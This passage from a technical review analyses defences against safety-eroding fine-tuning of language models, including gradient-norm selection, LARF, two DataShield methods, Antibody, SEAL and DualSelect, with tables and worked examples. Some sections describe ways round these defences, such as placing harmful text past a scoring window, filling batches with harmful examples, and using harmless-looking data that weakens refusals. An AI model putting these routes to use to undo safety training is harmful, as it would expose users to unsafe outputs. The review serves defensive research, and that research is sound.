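| High norm | 18.4% | 48.8 | 15.1% | 48.9 |
| Random | 12.7% | 57.0 | 9.8% | 52.8 |
| Moderate norm | 5.8% | 65.5 | 4.9% | 59.3 |

The three groups rank in the same order on both measures and both models, which is good evidence that the norm carries some information about safety. Moderate selection still made both models less safe than they were before training. According to the paper's text, harmfulness rose 1.5 to 2 times, but the table shows 2.8 times for Qwen2.5.

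Examples with the lowest norms were safer still. In a longer experiment with several tasks, switching from moderate to low-norm selection reduced attack success from 10.2% to 8.4% on Qwen2.5, from 18.3% to 13.3% on LLaMA-3.1 and from 6.0% to 3.0% on the smaller Qwen3-4B. It also lowered task accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Choosing the median is therefore a compromise between safety and learning, and a provider that cared mainly about safety would choose lower norms.

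### How much of the gain comes from the norm

In the longer experiment, Bach and colleagues used LoRA to train each model on four tasks in a row: Dolly, school mathematics, medical questions and reading comprehension. They used three random seeds and averaged the attack success rate over the training stages. Their comparison includes O-LoRA, which learns each new task in directions at right angles to the earlier ones. The last column gives results on HarmBench, a broader set of attacks.

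| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B | LLaMA-3.1-8B, HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7 ± 13.6 | 44.2 ± 22.5 | 16.6 ± 7.7 | 27.8 ± 3.7 |
| Random examples | 31.1 ± 14.3 | 31.9 ± 23.3 | 11.8 ± 5.8 | 17.2 ± 5.6 |
| Elastic Weight Consolidation | 17.4 ± 6.7 | 40.2 ± 11.8 | 14.1 ± 3.1 | 31.0 ± 6.7 |
| O-LoRA | 16.5 ± 19.7 | 23.3 ± 28.0 | 6.8 ± 6.5 | 10.0 ± 1.4 |
| Moderate norm | 10.2 ± 7.1 | 18.3 ± 17.3 | 6.0 ± 5.4 | 5.0 ± 3.4 |

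Moderate selection had the lowest average in every column, and its task accuracy was about the same as ordinary training or better. But it also trains on much less data, which by itself protects the model. On HarmBench, moderate selection reduced attack success by 22.8 points, while random selection reduced it by 10.6. Random selection is therefore the fair comparison, and selecting by the norm still improves on it, most clearly on Qwen2.5.

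The loss filter may explain much of the remaining gain. When Bach and colleagues varied the share of each batch that they kept on Qwen3-4B, the attack success rate was 6.0% with a fifth of the batch and 6.6% with three-fifths. The loss filter leaves only about 68% of a batch, so a method that keeps 60% trains on nearly everything that passes the filter. Staying close to the median norm therefore seems to matter little. Either the loss filter accounts for most of the gain, or removing the few examples with extreme norms is enough. The paper does not test the loss filter alone, an experiment that would separate these explanations and take little compute, because computing a loss needs no backward pass.

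The averages in the table are also of limited use to a provider because the results vary widely. On LLaMA-3.1, moderate selection averages 18.3%, with a standard deviation of 17.3 points. Bach and colleagues attribute such spreads to differences between the training stages, not to instability within a stage. If so, the average does not show how safe the model is after the last stage, which is what a customer needs to know.

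The order of the tasks made a larger difference than the method. When medical questions came before mathematics, LLaMA-3.1 had an attack success rate of 1.0% with moderate selection, 1.2% with O-LoRA and 7.8% with random selection. Random selection in that order was safer than moderate selection in the original order.

The results for Elastic Weight Consolidation are mixed. Its penalty on changes to important weights is

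(λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i before the new task, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of that weight on earlier data. The penalty for changing a weight is therefore larger if its gradients on the earlier data were large. The penalty halved attack success on Qwen2.5 but barely changed it on LLaMA-3.1. Bach and colleagues write that it made LLaMA-3.1 less safe, but their AdvBench figures improved slightly, from 44.2% to 40.2%. Only the HarmBench result is worse, and the spreads there overlap. They argue that the method protects the weights that matter for tasks, which may not be the ones that matter for refusals.

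Gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient longer than a limit, protected Qwen2.5 less than moderate selection did. Attack success was 36.7% with a limit of 1.0, 31.2% with 0.5 and 32.4% with 0.1, compared with 10.2% for moderate selection. If large gradients did the damage, shrinking them should have helped as much as removing the examples. Bach and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in particular examples and not in the size of their gradients.

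That conclusion is stronger than the test supports, because clipping is normally applied to the average gradient of the whole batch. Suppose two examples have gradients (10, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (5, 0.5), and clipping shortens it to about (1, 0.1), which the first example still dominates. Clipping each example's gradient to length 1 before averaging would give (0.5, 0.5), so it would be a better test of whether gradient size matters. These experiments also used AdamW, whose rescaling largely cancels any shrinking that affects every gradient equally.

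The method increased training time on Qwen2.5 by 51%, to 21.6 minutes per pass through Dolly on one high-end graphics card. The extra time comes from computing a separate gradient for each example, even though the model then learns from only a fifth of them. O-LoRA took 14.8 minutes, slightly longer than ordinary training.

### What a large norm indicates

Bach and colleagues examined 10,000 Dolly examples and found that high norms mostly go with short answers:

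| Group | Mean gradient norm | Mean loss per token | Mean answer length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low norm | 1.35 | 1.67 | 201.7 |
| Moderate norm | 3.89 | 2.33 | 54.6 |
| High norm | 16.77 | 5.23 | 11.5 |

Classification tasks made up 28.6% of the high-norm group, and questions about a supplied text another 15.2%. An aligned model tends to answer at length, so a one-word target has a low probability and a high loss. Bach and colleagues therefore think a high norm reflects a mismatch of format rather than unusual content.

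Length and loss could explain nearly all of the difference in gradient norm between the high and low groups. The loss of an example is an average over its tokens, and averaging n unrelated gradients of equal size shrinks the result by a factor of about √n. Answers of 11.5 tokens should then have norms about 4.2 times as large as answers of 201.7 tokens. If gradients also grow in proportion to the loss, the difference in loss contributes another factor of 3.1, for a total of 13. The measured ratio is 12.4. This rough calculation suggests that a provider could get similar scores from loss and length, without computing gradients.

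The method compares each example with the rest of its batch, so its protection is also questionable when a customer's data is uniform. If every example is a one-word label, some will always be closest to the median, and the method will train on them even if the format itself is dangerous. In a mixed dataset, the method may discard the labels that the customer most wanted the model to learn.

Bach and colleagues offer a deeper explanation, which they call elastic reversion, that examples with large gradients pull the model back towards its state before alignment. Some evidence supports this. Compared with moderate selection, training on high-norm examples left both models with next-token probabilities closer to those of the unaligned model and further from those of the aligned one.

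They also looked for the pull in the weights. They define the reversion direction as

r = (weights before alignment) − (weights after alignment)

and compare it with each example's gradient. Over all the weights the cosines were only about 0.006, so they use a measure called TopK-Cosine, which keeps just the 1,000 weights that alignment changed most in a given part of the model. To see what this does, take r = (3, −4, 0.1, 0.2) and a gradient of (0.6, −0.8, 2, −1). The ordinary cosine is 0.41, but the cosine over the two largest entries of r is 1.

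The differences were small. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the average was 0.119 for high-norm examples and 0.104 for moderate ones. In one part of LLaMA's last layer, the averages were 0.104 and 0.102. The correlation between norm and TopK-Cosine in the highlighted parts ranged from 0.18 to 0.41, so the norm accounts for 3% to 17% of the variation. LLaMA's last layer as a whole showed no significant correlation. The main text labels the Qwen results as the 7-billion-parameter model's, but the appendix gives the same figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

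The sign of the cosine is a more serious problem. Training subtracts the gradient from the weights, so a gradient with a positive cosine to r moves the model away from its unaligned state. Under the printed definitions, the positive cosines are therefore evidence against reversion. Bach and colleagues may have used the negative gradient, but they do not mention doing so. They call the analysis preliminary and point out that their selection method does not depend on it.

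### Hidden states from a chosen layer

Scores based on hidden states need only a forward pass. In LARF, Li, Li and colleagues first look for the layer where refusals are most sensitive. They count mistaken refusals, as in the search for safety layers, but here they do so while strengthening and weakening each layer by 10% or 20%. If a model refuses 60 prompts when a layer is strengthened by 10% and 40 when it is weakened by 10%, the layer scores (60 − 40) / 0.1 = 200. Layer 13 scored highest in Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 18 scored highest in Qwen2.5-7B.

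LARF then takes the hidden state at the last token of each training example in that layer. It computes the cosine similarity between this state and the average hidden state for harmful answers, then subtracts the cosine similarity between this state and the average for refusals. Bi-Anchoring makes the same comparison with gradients instead of hidden states.

To check the ranking, Li, Li and colleagues trained models on the 1,000 Alpaca examples that each method rated riskiest. If a method ranks well, these examples should damage safety much more than random ones. On Llama-3.1, HarmBench attack success was 39.0% with LARF's examples, 18.5% with random ones and only 12.5% with Bi-Anchoring's. But on Llama-3, LARF and Bi-Anchoring were almost level, at 35.5% and 35.0%, so the gradient score can work, but its quality depends on the model. The limit of ten answer tokens is another weakness, since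 an attacker could place harmful text after them.

Ranking examples well does not guarantee a good defence. Li, Li and colleagues used LARF to remove the riskiest fifth of three specialised datasets (code, medical questions and mathematics), but the benefit was small. On DirectHarm4, a set of requests about malware, drugs, phishing and disinformation, attack success averaged 20.1% across three models and three tasks, compared with 22.8% after removing a random fifth. For Llama-3.1 on mathematics, it did not change. Task performance stayed nearly the same. The datasets may have contained few risky examples, or the damage may have been spread too widely for a filter to catch.

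### Two methods named DataShield

Two groups published methods called DataShield in 2026. The methods are unrelated, and neither group tested the other's.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, start from the observation that models fine-tuned on harmless data can still tell harmful prompts from harmless ones but have become more willing to comply. They collect 100 harmful prompts, each with a harmful answer and a refusal, and subtract the average hidden state of the refusals from that of the harmful answers. The result is a compliance direction v. An example's score is

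score = (h_answer − h_prompt) · v

where h_answer is the average hidden state over the training answer and h_prompt is the hidden state at the prompt's last token. The latter stands in for the answer that the model would have given itself, which would take longer to generate. The method reads hidden states from the layer where harmful answers and refusals are easiest to separate along v. It chose layers 14, 14 and 19 for the same three models, each one higher than LARF's choice, and the difference may only reflect how the two groups number layers.

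Zhang, Zhou and colleagues removed the riskiest 20% of 10,000 examples and trained on the rest. The attack success rates on DirectHarm4 include these:

| Model and data | Before training | No filter | Bi-Anchoring | LARF | Zhang's DataShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 17.75% | 15.00% | 14.25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 52.00% | 39.50% | 32.50% |
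| Llama-3.1-8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 71.50% | 50.25% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 60.25% | 34.75% | 26.75% |

The hidden-state methods clearly beat the gradient method here. This fits the weight-restoring experiments with NLSR, where scores with and without gradients performed about equally well. But even after filtering, the models were far less safe than before training in three of the four cases. On Dolly, Llama-3.1 still answered almost half of the harmful requests.

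In the same results table, at least one model's figures on Dolly are probably wrong, which affects other comparisons. Llama-3's three Bi-Anchoring scores are identical to Qwen2.5's three scores for unfiltered training, and the two models also share all three GradSafe scores. These matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

In one test, an ordinary content classifier found examples that weaken safety about as well as LARF, though less well than DataShield. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues ranked Dolly examples by the probability that Llama Guard gave to "unsafe", whether or not it flagged them. After training on the 1,000 riskiest examples, Llama-3 had an attack success rate of 82.50% with this ranking, 81.50% with LARF's and 91.00% with DataShield's. Content detectors can therefore find some of the examples that weaken safety if a provider uses their probabilities. However, Dolly is not entirely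 harmless, since one of its prompts asks how to fake an illness to skip school. Llama Guard was much worse than DataShield at finding safe examples, with attack success rates of 66.75% and 2.00% respectively after training on the 1,000 lowest-ranked ones. Llama Guard was also the judge in these tests, which may have favoured its own ranking.

Wu, Qi and colleagues (2026) designed *DataShield* to produce scores that a provider can compute once and reuse for models not used in the scoring. They compute the scores with Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In each model, they pick three layers with LARF's scaling test and find the 16 main directions of the hidden states for harmful answers, and another 16 for safe answers. An example's score in one model is the share of its hidden state's squared length that lies in the harmful directions, minus the share in the safe directions. They average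 the scores across the three models and remove the highest-scoring fifth of the data.

They tested the filtered data on four other models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters. Averaged over these models, two datasets and two benchmarks, attack success was 48.0% without a filter, 42.4% after random removal, 24.9% with LARF, 23.7% with SOT, the best rival filter, and 15.1% with Wu's DataShield. DataShield's average is 8.6 points lower than SOT's, although the abstract claims a reduction of 14.6%. Scores for general usefulness fell by 0.4 or 0.5 points in all eight comparisons, which is unusually uniform for separate training runs.

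LARF and SOT transferred between models better than the motivation for Wu's DataShield implies. On Dolly, average attack success with LARF rose from 21.9% when it scored examples with the target model to 26.0% when it used a different model. With SOT, it rose from 20.4% to 24.6%. DataShield had 14.2% on the same data without seeing the target models, so most of its advantage comes from a better score rather than better transfer. Replacing DataShield's 16 directions with a single average raised attack success on HEx-PHI from 7.6% to 19.3% for Qwen3-4B.

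Wu and colleagues also built a version that keeps every example but leaves risky passages of the answer out of the training loss. Its average attack success rate was 14.9%, almost the same as when whole examples are removed. TOSS, an earlier method that masks single tokens, averaged 43.8%. Its masks depend on how one model divides text into tokens, and its attack success rate on Dolly fell from 44.9% to 25.4% when it could use the target model. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues did not test whether their DataShield transfers.

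All three groups found that hidden-state scores take much less time to compute than Bi-Anchoring. Li, Li and colleagues ranked Alpaca with LARF in half an hour on one graphics card, while Bi-Anchoring took three hours on four cards. On 10,000 Alpaca examples, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues measured 0.17 hours for LARF, 0.50 for their own method and 3.50 for Bi-Anchoring. For about 14,000 Dolly examples meant for a 27-billion-parameter model, Wu's DataShield took 64 minutes, LARF 133 and Bi-Anchoring 503. Much of the time DataShield saves comes from scoring with small models, and a provider could also use small models with LARF if it accepted the loss of about four points.

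### Long answers or short ones

The filters flag different harmless examples as dangerous. Bach and colleagues found that high-norm examples, which have very short answers, did the most damage, while low-norm examples, which average about 200 tokens, did the least. The hidden-state methods give the opposite result. The 1,000 Alpaca examples that LARF rated riskiest average between 333 and 354 tokens, depending on the model, compared with 138 for the whole dataset, and more than half are point-by-point answers. On Dolly, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues rate brainstorming and open questions as the riskiest categories. They rate classification and questions about a supplied text as the safest, but these two categories stand out in Bach's high-norm group.

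The training results support both rankings, so the conflict between them is hard to dismiss. Both groups trained Llama-3.1-8B on Dolly and used Llama Guard as the judge. In Zhang's DataShield experiments, attack success on DirectHarm4 was 84.75% after training on the 1,000 riskiest examples and 3.25% after training on the 1,000 safest. Bach and colleagues found a much smaller gap, 15.1% versus 4.9%, with the opposite relation between risk and length. The two studies used different numbers of examples, learning rates and harmful prompts.

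One possible explanation is that length is not the cause in either case. Low-norm examples have long answers and a low loss, so they may be answers that the aligned model would have written anyway and could learn little from. The long answers that DataShield flags may differ from the model's usual behaviour. Neither group of researchers compared examples of equal length. The most informative experiment would score the same Dolly examples with both methods and train on those where the scores disagree, with answer length held constant. Without this experiment, a provider has no good reason to filter out either long or short answers.

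## Giving some training examples more weight

A filter either keeps a training example or drops it. Weighting is the graded version: it scales how much each example contributes to the training step. For a model with parameters θ, a learning rate η and a batch of B examples with gradients g₁ to g_B, the update is

θ ← θ − η (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + w_B g_B)

Here wᵢ is the weight of example i, not one of the model's weights. Ordinary training sets every wᵢ to 1/B. A weight near zero nearly removes an example from training, while a large weight helps preserve the behaviour it trains. Filters, such as Bach and colleagues' selection by gradient norm, set some weights to exactly zero and the rest to the same value.

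### How Antibody prepares the model

The defence in *Antibody* acts both during alignment and during the user's fine-tuning. During alignment it flattens the harmful loss as Booster does, by penalising the drop in that loss after one simulated attack step. Booster multiplies this penalty by a fixed number, whereas Antibody recomputes the multiplier at every step:

λ = max(0, 5 − (s · a) / ‖s‖²)

where a is the gradient of the alignment loss and s is the gradient of the drop. Take s = (1, 0). If a = (2, 3), the alignment step already flattens the harmful loss, and λ is 3. If a = (−2, 3), it works against flatness, and λ rises to 7. The combined gradient a + λs is (5, 3) both times, so the model makes the same progress towards flatness.

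Antibody also adds a refusal term. The method simulates a step of harmful fine-tuning, computes the gradient of the loss on generic refusals at the resulting parameters, and applies that gradient to the original model. This should keep the likelihood of refusals high even after some harmful training, which matters because the example weights depend on it.

### From a refusal to a weight

During fine-tuning, Antibody compares how likely the model finds the customer's answer y with how likely it finds a generic refusal, drawn at random from a set of 100:

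r = log π(y | x) − log π(refusal | x)

It turns the scores in a batch into weights that sum to 1:

wᵢ = exp(rᵢ / τ) / (exp(r₁ / τ) + … + exp(r_B / τ))

The temperature τ is 1 by default, and a higher value would make the weights more equal. Since the loss is −log π, r is the loss on the refusal minus the loss on the answer. The weight therefore depends on losses, not on a gradient norm or cosine.

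The score separates the two kinds of example because the model is already aligned. On a harmful prompt it should find a refusal more likely than the harmful answer, so r is low. On a mathematics problem a refusal is unlikely, and r rises further as the model learns the task. Here is an invented batch with τ = 1:

| Example | Loss on answer | Loss on refusal | r | exp(r) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
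| A, harmless | 6 | 9 | 3 | 20.09 | 0.721 |
| B, harmless | 7 | 9 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.265 |
| C, harmless but unusual | 10 | 9 | −1 | 0.37 | 0.013 |
| D, harmful | 8 | 4 | −4 | 0.02 | 0.0007 |

Suppose examples A, B, C and D have gradients (2, 0), (1, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 8), where the first entry improves performance on the customer's task and the second weakens refusals. With equal weights of 0.25, the weighted average gradient is (1.5, 2). With Antibody's weights it is about (1.75, 0.005), so the harmful part almost vanishes. But C also loses about 95% of its influence, although it is harmless.

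### What Antibody's parts contribute

The *Antibody* experiments fine-tuned Llama-2-7B with LoRA on user data with a harmful ratio of 0.2. The researchers found that the alignment, attack and test data in earlier studies overlapped, so they built three separate sets. The harmful scores were as follows.

| Defence | SST2 | AG News | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
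| Plain alignment | 36.29 | 34.57 | 23.94 | 39.48 | 62.61 |
| Vaccine | 44.16 | 39.73 | 23.60 | 55.94 | 60.04 |
| Lisa | 22.94 | 20.93 | 5.86 | 11.44 | 60.97 |
| Booster | 14.31 | 15.88 | 9.06 | 36.91 | 65.20 |
| Antibody | 1.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 24.18 | 63.51 |

Antibody nearly eliminated unsafe answers on three tasks but not on AlpacaEval, where Lisa did much better. The formal argument for Antibody may explain this, because it assumes that training on harmless examples does not change the loss on harmful ones, since the two are too different. That is plausible for sentiment labels, but AlpacaEval, like the harmful data, consists of open-ended questions. The AlpacaEval figures also come from a single run, while the others are averages over three.

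A provider could get much of this protection by aligning with Booster and then fine-tuning with Lisa. Averaged over the first three tasks, that combination had a harmful score of 1.84 on Llama-2-7B, compared with 1.32 for Antibody. On Gemma-2-9B, the combination was better, with a score of 2.72 against Antibody's 4.71. Antibody was 2.67 points more accurate on the Llama model.

Adding Antibody's parts one at a time on GSM8K gave these results:

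| Parts in use | Harmful score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.94 | 10.90 |
| Flat-loss alignment | 13.02 | 16.00 |
| Flat-loss alignment and weights | 4.44 | 13.83 |
| All three | 1.24 | 15.07 |

The weights removed about two-thirds of the remaining harm and lowered accuracy by about two points. The refusal term seems to work mainly through the weights. Adding it to Booster, which has no such weights, lowered the harmful score from 9.06 to 5.34 with 1,000 user examples but raised it from 44.49 to 48.45 with 2,500.

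Two useful controls are missing. The first would apply the weights to a model with ordinary alignment, to show how much their benefit depends on the special alignment. The second would shuffle the weights within each batch. Uneven weights effectively reduce the number of examples the model learns from, so the four in the invented batch count for about as much as 1.7 equally weighted ones. Training on less data protects a model by itself, as random selection did in the experiments of Bach and colleagues, and only shuffling the weights would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

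Alignment took 5.81 hours instead of 1.00, but the provider does it only once. Fine-tuning, which the provider repeats for every customer, took 0.46 hours per job instead of 0.26.

### Protecting the refusals that a model forgets first

Chen, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, weight the provider's alignment data instead of the user data. They first simulate an attack by fine-tuning an aligned model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data. During training, they repeatedly test the model on the alignment prompts. If the model ever switches from a safe to a harmful answer on a prompt, that example joins the vulnerable group. The rest form a second, larger group. Many of the same examples proved vulnerable across three tasks and three ratios of harmful data.

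The algorithm then aligns the model while adjusting how often it samples each group. At each step it picks a group with probability q and draws a batch from that group. It computes a loss f that mixes the ordinary loss with the loss after a small worst-case shift in the parameters. Then it multiplies the group's q by exp(ηf / q), where η is a step size, and rescales both groups' probabilities to sum to 1.

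Suppose both groups start at q = 0.5, with η = 0.1, f = 2 for the vulnerable group and f = 1 for the other. Drawing the vulnerable group raises its probability to 0.60, while drawing the other group raises that group's probability only to 0.55. Over many steps, the model therefore trains more on whichever group it currently handles worse.

Sampling a group with probability q has the same average effect as multiplying its gradient by q. If a fifth of the examples are vulnerable and q is 0.5, each vulnerable example gets four times the weight of each of the rest. This weight comes from the group's loss, and the algorithm uses a gradient norm only to set the length of the parameter shift.

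Chen, Han and colleagues trained all the parameters of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. Averaged over four tasks with a harmful ratio of 0.1, the harmful score was 34.51 with plain alignment, 31.28 with Vaccine and 24.82 with their method. Accuracy did not fall. The method also helped when the SST2 data contained no harmful examples, reducing the score from 23.11 to 12.35. Variants of the method on SST2 with a harmful ratio of 0.1 show where the gain comes from:

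| Variant | Harmful score |
|---|---|
| Plain alignment | 32.87 |
| Only the vulnerable group | 29.26 |
| Fixed sampling by inverse group size | 28.64 |
| No groups | 26.42 |
| A tenth of the examples swapped between groups | 21.08 |
| Full method | 20.00 |

Half of the improvement remained without any groups, presumably because of the parameter shift. Fixed sampling was worse than using no groups, so giving fragile examples more weight helped only when that weight adapted during training.

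Chen, Han and colleagues reused the Llama groups to align Qwen2.5-7B and reduced its harmful score from 33.07 to 22.11. They conclude that the same examples are fragile in both models. But swapping a tenth of the examples worsened the score by only about one point, so the method may work even with inaccurate groups. A run with entirely random groups would help distinguish these explanations.

### Learning a ranking of the user data

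Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *SEAL*, learn a weight for every user example by solving two nested problems. The inner problem trains a model on the weighted user data. The outer problem chooses the weights so that this model has the lowest possible loss on a set of safe data:

min over w of L_safe(θ*(w)), where θ*(w) minimises w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + w_N ℓ_N(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on user example i. An exact solution would need a full training run for every change to the example weights. SEAL avoids this by training two copies of the model side by side, one on safe data and weighted user data, the other on weighted user data alone. If an example has a loss of 2.0 in the first copy and 1.2 in the second, fitting the safe data has made the example harder to fit, so SEAL lowers its weight. SEAL raises the weight of an example with losses of 1.0 and 1.1.

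By default, however, the experiments use a version that needs less compute and has no second copy. It assumes that a large model could bring every user loss close to zero, so it replaces the gap of 0.8 with the full loss of 2.0. This lowers the weight of any example that the first copy fits badly, whether the example is unsafe or merely difficult. SEAL's weights come from a ranker trained on a loss, rather than from gradient norms or cosines.

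SEAL then uses the weights only to rank the examples. It fine-tunes on the top-ranked share of the data, 80% in the main experiments, and gives those examples equal weight.

Those experiments suit the method unusually well. The user data combined 90,000 examples from SlimOrca, a general instruction set, with 22,000 potentially unsafe examples from another source. The "safe" data were 112,000 further SlimOrca examples. A ranker could therefore succeed by recognising SlimOrca's style without learning anything about safety. The 80% cut-off also matches SlimOrca's share of the user data almost exactly, and a real provider would not know that share.

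Shen and colleagues measured success by how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to those of a model trained on all the data. On HEx-PHI prompts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct won 69.29% of these comparisons when trained on data selected by SEAL and 56.31% when trained on randomly selected data. These win rates don't measure how many answers were unsafe.

On another model, Merlinite-7B, random selection did as well as SEAL when both kept 20% of the data. Random selection raised the safety win rate by 15.2 points, while SEAL raised it by 14.5 and 14.2 points with rankers trained on two smaller models. When both kept 80%, SEAL gained 15.7 and 19.1 points and random selection gained 5.0. The ranking is therefore useful mainly to a provider that wants to keep most of the customer's data. Training the ranker took 14 to 20 hours, about as long as ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset.

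### Weights from gradient directions

No defence published in 2025 or 2026 appears to set the weights in the update directly by gradient cosine. The closest is DualSelect, which Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Two to Tango*, derive from a formula of this kind:

b = ℓ − μ cos(g, g_safe)

wᵢ = exp(−bᵢ / γ) / (exp(−b₁ / γ) + … + exp(−b_B / γ))

Here ℓ is the example's loss, g is its gradient, g_safe is a safety gradient, and μ and γ are constants. If μ = γ = 1, two examples that both have a loss of 1.5, and whose gradients have cosines of 0.1 and −0.1 with g_safe, get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. If the second example's loss were 1.0, it would get the larger weight, 0.57, even though its gradient conflicts with the safety gradient. Cosines between whole-model gradients are usually small, so the ranking depends mostly on the loss unless μ is large.

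In practice, DualSelect does not use these weights. It ranks the examples in each batch by b and keeps the best until it has 90% of the answer tokens. At the start of each pass through the data, it also picks the tenth of the alignment examples that combine a high loss with strong conflict with recent task gradients. These examples supply the safety gradient, and DualSelect adds a multiple of it to every update. Chen, Zhang and colleagues report an average safety win rate at least 5.10 points above the best rival on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. That figure is for the whole method, so it does not show how much the cosine contributes.

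Other recent methods also score examples using gradients or parameter updates, but don't use the scores to weight each example's contribution to training. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* projects the parameter update that an example causes onto a dangerous direction and a safe direction, then takes the difference between the two projections as the score. This score is continuous, so a provider could convert it into a weight. *GradShield* (2026) estimates each example's influence on safety and removes examples whose score is above a threshold.

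The methods that do apply graded weights don't get them from gradient scores. *Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (2025) infers a weight for each user example from the alignment data and the user data. *Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning via Push-Pull Distributional Alignment* (2026) presents SOT, the filter that came second to Wu's DataShield. SOT learns weights that move the user data closer to safe examples and away from harmful ones, then uses these weights to select examples and to weight the training loss.

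### Where weighting fails

A harmful example can get a large weight if the rest of its batch scores worse. Antibody's weights sum to 1 across each batch, so in a batch of four harmful examples with scores of −3, −4, −5 and −6, the weights are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03, and the model takes a full training step on harmful data. The published tests only go up to a harmful ratio of 0.25, where a batch of 16 almost always contains harmless examples.

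The choice of refusal can also inflate the score. If a model is certain to refuse but spreads its probability evenly over 100 wordings, each wording has a probability of 0.01, and r is 4.6 higher when measured against one wording than against all of them together. The formula also compares whole answers without correcting for length, which favours short harmful answers. *Antibody* reports a test with 100 added harmful examples from a different source, which still scored below the harmless ones, but it gives only the distribution of scores, not how safe the finished model was.

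Harmless-looking data are a different problem because their prompts don't call for a refusal. The list-style Alpaca answers that weaken safety would probably get ordinary or high weights. Antibody's test with p = 0 provides little evidence about this, since the GSM8K data it used raised the harmful score to only 2.05 even without a defence.

Useful examples lose weight when they resemble what the score penalises. Suppose a customer wants to stop a model from refusing questions about killing a computer process. The model assigns a high probability to refusing, so Antibody gives low weights to the examples that would correct the mistake. A cosine weight would similarly reduce the influence of many mathematics and code examples, because Zhang and colleagues found that their gradients oppose the safety gradient more often than not. *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* (2026)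 adds that useful and harmful signals are often mixed within one answer, so a single weight for the whole answer cannot separate them. Its method, TOSS, scores tokens instead, but it protected models less well than whole-example filters in experiments by Wu and colleagues.

Weights can also become less reliable as fine-tuning changes the model. SEAL fixes its ranking before fine-tuning begins, so it cannot adjust. Antibody recomputes its weights for every batch, but it uses the model that the attack is changing. If harmful training raised D's score in the invented batch from −4 to 1, its weight would grow about 135-fold, from 0.0007 to 0.089, and the model would then learn from D even faster. This feedback may be why Antibody's harmful score rises sharply at a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, ten times the default.

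Scores from a frozen copy of the aligned model would break the loop, but they would not improve as the model learned the customer's task. The *Antibody* experiments do not include this variant. *Learning to Stay Safe* (2026) uses a separate safety critic, a model that rates the risk during training. When the rated risk is high, the method gives more weight to staying close to the original model and less to fitting the customer's answers. The method can also average the rating over recent steps, which makes the rating steadier but slower to react to a sudden run of harmful examples.

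## Checking whether the selection is stable

A provider that computes a safety score on one set of harmful prompts should select roughly the same weights or layers when it uses another set. If the selection changes a lot, the defence may be protecting weights or layers that reflect quirks of the prompts instead of those behind the model's refusals. Li, Su and colleagues tested this for four published methods.

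One paper proposes three conditions for a safety region. Changing the region should change how the model answers harmful prompts, the change should leave the model's other abilities intact, and different harmful datasets should lead to the same region. Earlier studies had checked the first two conditions to some extent, but not the third.

### Ten datasets, one measure of overlap

The four methods are SNIP and Wanda (counted as one), the neuron selection of Zhao and colleagues, NLSR, and the search for safety layers. For the first three, Li, Su and colleagues took the dataset from the original paper and drew nine more of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public collection of harmful questions with answers. Each dataset had 128 examples for SNIP and Wanda, 200 for neurons and 2,000 for NLSR. They ran each method on all ten datasets and measured the overlap by intersection over union:

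overlap = (members that all ten selections contain) / (members that at least one selection contains)

An overlap of 1 means the ten selections are identical, and 0 means no member appears in all ten. They then ran each method on ordinary Alpaca instructions to get a general-ability selection, removed its members from the original ten selections, and measured the overlap again.

| Method and model | Overlap | Overlap without general-ability members |
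|---|---|---|
| SNIP, four models | 0.28 to 0.46 | 0.15 to 0.26 |
| Wanda, four models | 0.55 to 0.72 | 0.25 to 0.37 |
| Neurons, four models | 0.48 to 0.62 | 0.14 to 0.19 |
| NLSR, Llama-3-8B | 0.39 | 0.08 |
| NLSR, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| NLSR, Mistral-7B | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The ranges for SNIP and Wanda also cover different thresholds. On Llama-2-7B-chat, for example, the SNIP overlap rose from 0.29 for the top 1% of weights to 0.42 for the top 9%. Redrawing the original dataset with five random seeds barely changed these figures, with standard deviations of at most 0.006. Li, Su and colleagues conclude that the methods find patterns specific to a dataset rather than one stable region.

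### What a low overlap means

The overlap can be low even when any two selections share most of their members. Suppose two selections of 100 weights share 80. Their union has 120 members, so the overlap is 80/120 = 0.67. If ten selections share the same 80 and each has 20 members that appear in no other, the union grows to 80 + 10 × 20 = 280 and the overlap falls to 0.29, close to the lowest SNIP result. Other patterns can also produce 0.29, but if the ten selections are equal in size, pairs of them always share at least two-thirds of their members on average.

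Random selection would produce far less overlap. Two random selections of 1% of a model's weights would have an overlap of about 0.005, and ten would have almost no weights in common. SNIP and Wanda therefore select much of the same set each time, though not all of it. NLSR fails by this standard on Mistral. It selects 20% of the LoRA entries, so an overlap of 0.01 means that at most 5% of each selection appears in all ten.

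However, agreement above chance does not show that the shared weights are related to safety. SNIP and Wanda both multiply by the size of the weight, which is the same for every dataset, so some agreement is expected whatever the data. This may also explain why Wanda is more stable than SNIP, since its other factor, the size of the weight's inputs, probably varies less between texts than a gradient does. Ten selections from harmless datasets would be a better baseline than random ones.

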